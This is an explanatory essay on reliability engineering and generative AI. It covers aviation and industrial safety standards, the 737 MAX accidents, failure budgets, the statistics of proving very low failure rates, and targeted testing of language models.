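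For software, the usual standard is DO-178C. It sets 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and 26 for Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects. At Level A, developers must be able to trace the code back to written requirements, and their tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. Meeting all 71 objectives does not entitle a developer to claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, or any other rate.

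IEC 61508 uses both approaches. A safety integrity level is a range of failure probabilities, and Omron notes that it also affects how rigorously engineers must develop the system. But nobody knows how much each extra requirement for rigour lowers the failure rate. The best evidence that rigour works is the record of software already in service, which is weaker evidence for new kinds of software.

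### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, has larger engines than older 737s, mounted further forward. Their size and position changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

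Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. That classification relaxed the numerical target from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ per hour. More importantly, it allowed a design that depended on one sensor, because the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions.

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew with a miscalibrated sensor. The crew switched off the automatic trim and landed safely, but they didn't record this in the log they left for the mechanics. On the aircraft's next flight, its MCAS software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before a different crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the software. The fleet kept flying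 while Boeing worked on a correction. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a sensor failure, killing 157 people.

The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had triggered only MCAS. In the accidents, the bad sensor reading also set off several warnings, which made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong.

Safety depended heavily on the pilots, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose false activations occurred at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for a major failure, and pilots failed to recover from one in ten (an invented figure). The crash rate would then be 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

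A safety case doesn't normally include a probability of crew error, and the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate one. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the analysis may treat the crew's response as successful. This in effect assigns the pilots a failure probability of zero, based on a yes-or-no judgement. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times, and the FAA's 2024 guidance does so. Under that guidance, manufacturers should also verify that crews will recognise the warnings, and change the design if crews can't respond satisfactorily.

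The mistake was in the specification for MCAS and the assumptions behind it. MCAS did what the specification required, so more rigorous programming would not have prevented the crashes.

### A budget for a generative component

The same arithmetic can be applied to a generative model. In this invented example, a model gives instructions to the operators of a chemical plant:

- It gives 100 answers an hour, and 1% are wrong in a way that could cause harm. That is one dangerous answer an hour.
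- A human reviewer misses 5% of these, which leaves 0.05 an hour.
- An automatic interlock, which blocks dangerous actions, fails once in 1,000 times. That leaves 5 × 10⁻⁵ harmful events an hour.

This is one harmful event every 20,000 hours of continuous operation, or a little over two years. The rate is five times the upper limit for SIL 1, the least demanding level, in continuous use. By the aviation table, it would be acceptable only for minor failures.

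| Change to the example | Harmful events per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The model's error rate falls to 0.1% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The model's error rate falls to 0.1%, but the reviewer then misses 30% of errors | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The plant adds a second, independent interlock that is equally reliable | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The interlock lets through one in ten of the errors that the reviewer misses | 5 × 10⁻³ |

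In the third row, people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, as they did in the luggage-screening experiments. Cutting the model's errors to a tenth then makes the plant less than twice as safe.

Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that the interlock is just as likely to stop an error the reviewer missed as any other error. If the model, the reviewer and the interlock all rely on the same outdated wiring diagram, they may all make the same mistake. The last row shows the rate without independence, which is 100 times higher, at about one harmful event every eight days.

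Engineers would normally do this calculation in reverse. Zhao argues that the reliability required of a language model must be derived from the requirements of the larger system it is part of, accounting for that system's safeguards and their dependencies. If the plant can tolerate one harmful event in a million hours, the model in the original example can give a dangerous answer at most once in 5,000 answers. Without the interlock, the limit would be one in five million.

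A model would not qualify for a safety integrity level just by meeting the numerical target. Each level applies to a particular safety function, and the developers would also have to satisfy the standard's requirements for how they built the model.

### Machine learning in safety functions

Those requirements are hard to apply to machine learning. A programmer can explain which requirement a line of code implements, but nobody can do the same for each of the billions of numbers in a language model. Testing every line of the program that runs the model reveals almost nothing about the model's answers.

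The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, is more open to AI and sorts the technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, the second needs additional methods that engineers can identify, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. A language model that answers open-ended questions would probably belong in the third class, though a small network with a narrow task might not. Products can't be certified against the report because it contains guidance rather than requirements.

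Aviation regulators are addressing AI in steps. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA distinguished systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and proposed starting with lower-risk uses. EASA's guidance from the same year covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to show that the training data represent those conditions. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications. These methods are much better suited to a network that finds runways in camera images than to a chatbot, because engineers can describe the range of runways, weather and lighting the network will encounter.

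### Questions without defined hazards

A more basic objection is that the method needs a list of hazards, and an open-ended chatbot has none. According to the *IEC61508 Guide*, engineers derive what a safety function must do from the hazard analysis. Ladkin quotes the standard's definition, which requires such a function to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". For a boiler, the event is an explosion and the safe state is to have the fuel off. Whether a chatbot's false sentence about a drug is hazardous depends on its use, since the same sentence may be harmless in a school essay but fatal to a patient who relies on it.

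Even complex software may have only a few main ways to fail. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its three main failures are a false alert, misleading information and no prediction. A chatbot's failures also fit into a few categories, such as a false statement or a missing warning. Engineers know what a false windshear alert does to a flight, but the harm from a chatbot's false statement is harder to determine because it depends on who asked and why.

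Abstention is often a safe state. Someone who gets no answer about a tax deadline can look it up elsewhere. But someone who asks how to stop heavy bleeding may be worse off with "I don't know" than with a mostly correct answer. In such a case the chatbot may have no safe state to fall back on, like an aircraft in flight and unlike a level crossing.

Protection is still possible without a safe state. Ladkin points out that an airbag hardly fits the standard's definition of a safety function, because it doesn't return a crashing car to a safe state, but it does make injuries less severe. The Utah acne pilot similarly reduces the severity of harm by limiting the AI to preapproved creams. That limit also makes a hazard analysis possible, because doctors can list what each cream might do to each kind of patient.

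The nearest precedent for general chatbots may be the equipment for evacuating an airliner. Evacuations vary so much that neither the FAA nor EASA could find a way to calculate the probability that this equipment fails when people need it. They exempted it from the numerical targets and instead require particular design features or specific reliability tests. A regulator could similarly require a chatbot to direct people to emergency services when they describe certain symptoms. The regulator could test whether the chatbot does so without estimating how often its other answers cause harm.

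## How a very low error rate is demonstrated

Setting a reliability target is much easier than showing that a system meets it. The simplest evidence is a long test without failures, and a short calculation gives the required length.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean test can't show that p is zero, but it makes large values of p implausible. Statisticians commonly rule out any p that would give such a clean test less than 5% of the time. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies

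(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

Showing that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

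Such a test also rejects many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁵ has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 trials without a failure, and one with a rate of 10⁻⁶ has a 74% chance. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a system with a failure rate less than a tenth of the target. If the test allows one failure, a system that beats the target is more likely to pass, but the test needs about 474,000 trials.

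### Why testing alone falls short

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how reliable an observer should expect a program to be after watching it run for t hours without a failure. If the observer began with no idea of the failure rate, the chance that the program runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 99% chance of running for ten more without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running for a million more. The chance is 50% when s equals t, so an observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure must first watch the program run for a billion hours without one.

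An observer with good prior reasons to trust the program needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons. In one published example, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without a failure after a 1,000-hour test essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

Finding and correcting faults doesn't solve the problem either. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and correcting them improves the program less.

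Even a single fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years, like many of those in the IBM study mentioned in the previous section, has a failure rate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 23 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure. Adams, who carried out the study, also found that large systems eventually reach a point where a correction is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed to fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They also extrapolated from six experimental programs whose failure rates had fallen steadily as programmers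 removed bugs. Even if that trend continued indefinitely, finding just the last bug that had to be removed to reach the required failure rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Engineers can calculate the reliability of a majority vote from separate tests of moderately reliable programs only if the programs fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did not. Butler and Finelli show that testing can't establish independence at very low failure rates. Suppose three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if the failures were independent, the voting system would have a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If two programs actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing still has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The engineers could then assume independence and estimate a failure rate more than 300 times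 too low.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that seldom act but are quick to test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from their 1.14 million years to 16 days. A language model can also answer test questions much faster than one user would ask them. But someone has to check each answer, and that often takes longer than producing it.

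*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back after twenty years, describes the same shift. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the limit was increasingly how far engineers could trust the test equipment and the procedure for judging the results. Littlewood and Strigini also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

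### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes a similar calculation for self-driving cars. It uses the 2013 rates for American drivers, which were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The table shows how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support three kinds of claim with 95% confidence.

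| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one (if none occur in the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't show by test driving alone, before release, that their cars cause fewer deaths. Injuries are common enough that some claims about them are practical to test. Similarly, a chatbot's developer can measure how often its answers contain any error long before measuring how often an error kills someone.

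### The Five-Nines study

"Five nines" reliability (99.999%) means ten failures in a million answers, while three nines (99.9%) means 1,000. Measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ by random testing, with a standard error of a tenth of its value, takes about ten million trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer.

A program generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine word problems by changing the names and numbers. The problems are like those in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions that good models nearly always answer correctly. In one version, Jamie can juggle 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. The question is how many golf balls are blue. The program also calculates the right answer to each version, which is 24 in this case.

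The researchers tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting. For each problem, they took a majority vote of 4 to 24 answers and counted a tie as a failure. To save computation, they drew the votes from a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per problem.

The failures were heavily concentrated on a few inputs:

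- On the juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one example it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12. The template allows 31 fractions in that position, so a problem with 2/7 was more than 100 times as likely to fail as a problem with one of the others.
- On a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio contained one cup of water. The model often converted cups to teaspoons, which the problem didn't require.
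- On a problem about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini's failures occurred when the field measured 35 hectares or square yards. One of its recurring mistakes was in 35 × 43.

The concentration increased with the number of votes, because voting removes only the slips that don't recur.

Kim and colleagues used this pattern to direct their tests towards likely failures, with a technique called the cross-entropy method:

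1. Test a batch of problems in which every value of each blank is equally likely.
2. Find the values that appear in the failures, and use them more often in the next batch.
3. Repeat this for ten rounds.
4. Mix in some ordinary random sampling, so that every problem can still come up.
5. When calculating the failure rate, give less weight to failures on problems that the test used more often than ordinary sampling would.

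Suppose a troublesome fraction appears in 3% of ordinary problems but in 50% of the test problems. Each failure on a problem with that fraction then counts as 3/50, or 0.06, of a failure. If the test has 1,000 problems and the model fails five, all containing that fraction, the failures count as 0.3 in total, which gives an estimated failure rate of 0.03%. At that rate, an ordinary random test of 1,000 problems would have a 74% chance of finding no failures.

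Random testing needed 156 times as many inferences as this method for an equally precise estimate in the best case, which was Gemini on the fruit problem with 16 votes. The study counts one inference per problem tested, however many votes it takes. In most other cases, random testing needed between 1 and 17 times as many, and the two methods needed almost the same number where a model's failures were spread widely. The method could still separate models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On one template with 16 votes, the failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen, so all three were right more than 99.9% of the time.

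Despite its title, the study measured no failure rate as low as 0.001%; the lowest was 0.017%. For several combinations of model and template, the researchers saw no failures and gave an upper bound of 0.00053%. That bound is only approximate because it treats a million draws from the stored answers as a million fresh trials.

The method also uses failures in one batch to direct the next, so a batch with no failures does not improve the search. The largest batches had 100,000 problems, so at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ the search would almost certainly never find a failure to guide it.

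Templates suit this approach because their blanks have a known list of values, each with a known probability, and a program can calculate every answer. Nobody can list all the open questions that people might ask about medicine, or say how probable each one is, so a tester can't calculate the weights. Many open questions also need an expert to judge the answer. A tester can still group questions by subject or length and look for clusters of failures, but a cluster that doesn't follow those groups will be hard to find.

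### Reliability for a particular user

A low failure rate measured on arithmetic templates applies to people who ask those problems in the same proportions. Zhao argues that reliability is always relative to a specified user or group of users and the conditions in which they use the system. The operational profile describes that use by giving the probability P(x) of each request x. If f(x) is the probability that the system fails on x, the overall failure probability is the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all requests. Two people using the same model can have different failure rates because their values of P(x) differ.

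Zhao cites GPT-4o's scores on two reading tests, 90.9% and 55.2%. If 80% of a user's questions resembled the first test and 20% resembled the second, about 16% of the answers would be wrong. With the proportions reversed, about 38% would be wrong. Users may also disagree about what counts as a failure, for example whether "I don't know" is acceptable.

A model can be more likely to fail on one wording of a request than on another. In research that Zhao cites, changing only the format of the prompt changed an older Llama model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A tester who uses one tidy version of each question may therefore learn little about how the model handles the versions people type.

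Zhao distinguishes tests meant to find faults from acceptance tests, which estimate how often the system will fail in use. Fault-finding tests are like a driving instructor making a learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, while acceptance tests are like an examiner watching the learner drive under fairly normal conditions. *Humanity's First Exam* is a fault-finding test, so its error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

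A test designed to find faults can help estimate reliability if the tester weights the results to correct for how the questions were chosen, as the Five-Nines method does. But weighting cannot correct for kinds of request that the test left out.

Zhao suggests that a claim about a customer-service chatbot specify a population, a unit and a limit. The company would accept a version of the chatbot only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures per billing conversation was below 2.5%. Serious failures include giving wrong billing advice and disclosing private account details. In Zhao's illustration, the estimated rate is 1.8% but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the company shouldn't accept the chatbot yet. Twelve failures in 670 independent conversations would give roughly these figures. This result doesn't prove that the true rate is above 2.5%, and a longer test might bring the upper bound below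 that limit.

### What voids a claim

Suppose a chatbot has answered 300,000 questions without an error, which gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁵. Several things can invalidate that figure.

The bound applies only to the version of the system that was tested, including its instructions, search tools and filters as well as the model. Zhao cites a 2023 study that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. Even a correction can introduce a new fault, so a developer who relies on testing alone has to restart the count of test questions after each change. At 10,000 questions a day, a test of 300,000 would take a month, which may be longer than the version stays in service.

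The bound from a test may no longer hold if use changes. If only 300 of the test questions were about tax, the test supports an upper bound of 1% on the error rate for tax questions. This hardly affects the overall bound while tax questions make up 0.1% of use. If they grow to 10% of use at the end of the tax year, the test no longer rules out an overall error rate of about 0.1%, which is 100 times the original bound.

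The bound holds only if the trials are independent. The 300,000 answers might come from 3,000 conversations of 100 answers each. In the extreme case where all the answers in a conversation are right or wrong together, there are only 3,000 independent trials and the bound rises to 0.1%. Asking the same few questions thousands of times has a similar effect.

*An unreliable judge.* A judge that wrongly rejects one correct answer in 1,000 would report about 300 errors in this test even if the chatbot made none. A chatbot with a true error rate of 10⁻⁵ would make about three, and someone would have to find them among the false alarms. Mistakes in answer keys cause the same problem. A judge that misses half of all errors at random only doubles the upper bound on the error rate. But if a judge always accepts a particular misconception, the test can't bound the rate of that error, however many trials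 it includes.

### Design arguments and operating experience

Engineers can reply that, besides a system's test results, they know how they designed it, which methods they used and how similar systems have performed. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers begin with an explicit claim, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. They can then look for evidence that supports that claim.

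Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence helps, but think it usually falls far short of what the most demanding targets require. If all n systems produced by a development method have met their target, someone who began with no opinion of the method would put the chance that the next one does at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of failure. Combining a good record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

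Formal proofs can do better. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries suggest that some now exist, at least for narrow properties such as not crashing.

By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini were treating proofs and careful development as evidence that a program might have no faults, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate. If engineers can justify 99% confidence that a program is perfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 1%, however long it runs. By comparison, a failure condition at aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 14% chance of occurring in the 150-million-hour fleet described earlier. Nobody could justify such confidence in a language model that answers open questions, but engineers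 might be able to justify it for a small program that checks the model's output.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, shows that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Where it is possible, a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

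Another approach is to avoid relying on failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate. Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which encouraged separate backup systems. Designers have since faced stricter requirements. Littlewood and Strigini report a requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per demand for the protection system of a proposed British reactor, compared with 10⁻⁷ for Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

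Operating experience can eventually supply the evidence that testing can't, as self-driving cars show. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 275 million in RAND's first calculation. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had. This is much stronger evidence than any test before release could have given, though it comes from the company itself and the software changed along the way. Deaths remain hard to assess because, at the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three over that distance, too few for a precise comparison.

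This kind of experience comes only after the public has taken the risk, and a good record can end suddenly. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within their limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Usage data builds up far faster for chatbots than for cars, because people ask chatbots so many questions. But a serious crash leaves damage and usually a police report, while a false answer often leaves no record. The person who asked may never learn that it was false, so a million answers without a complaint could still include errors.
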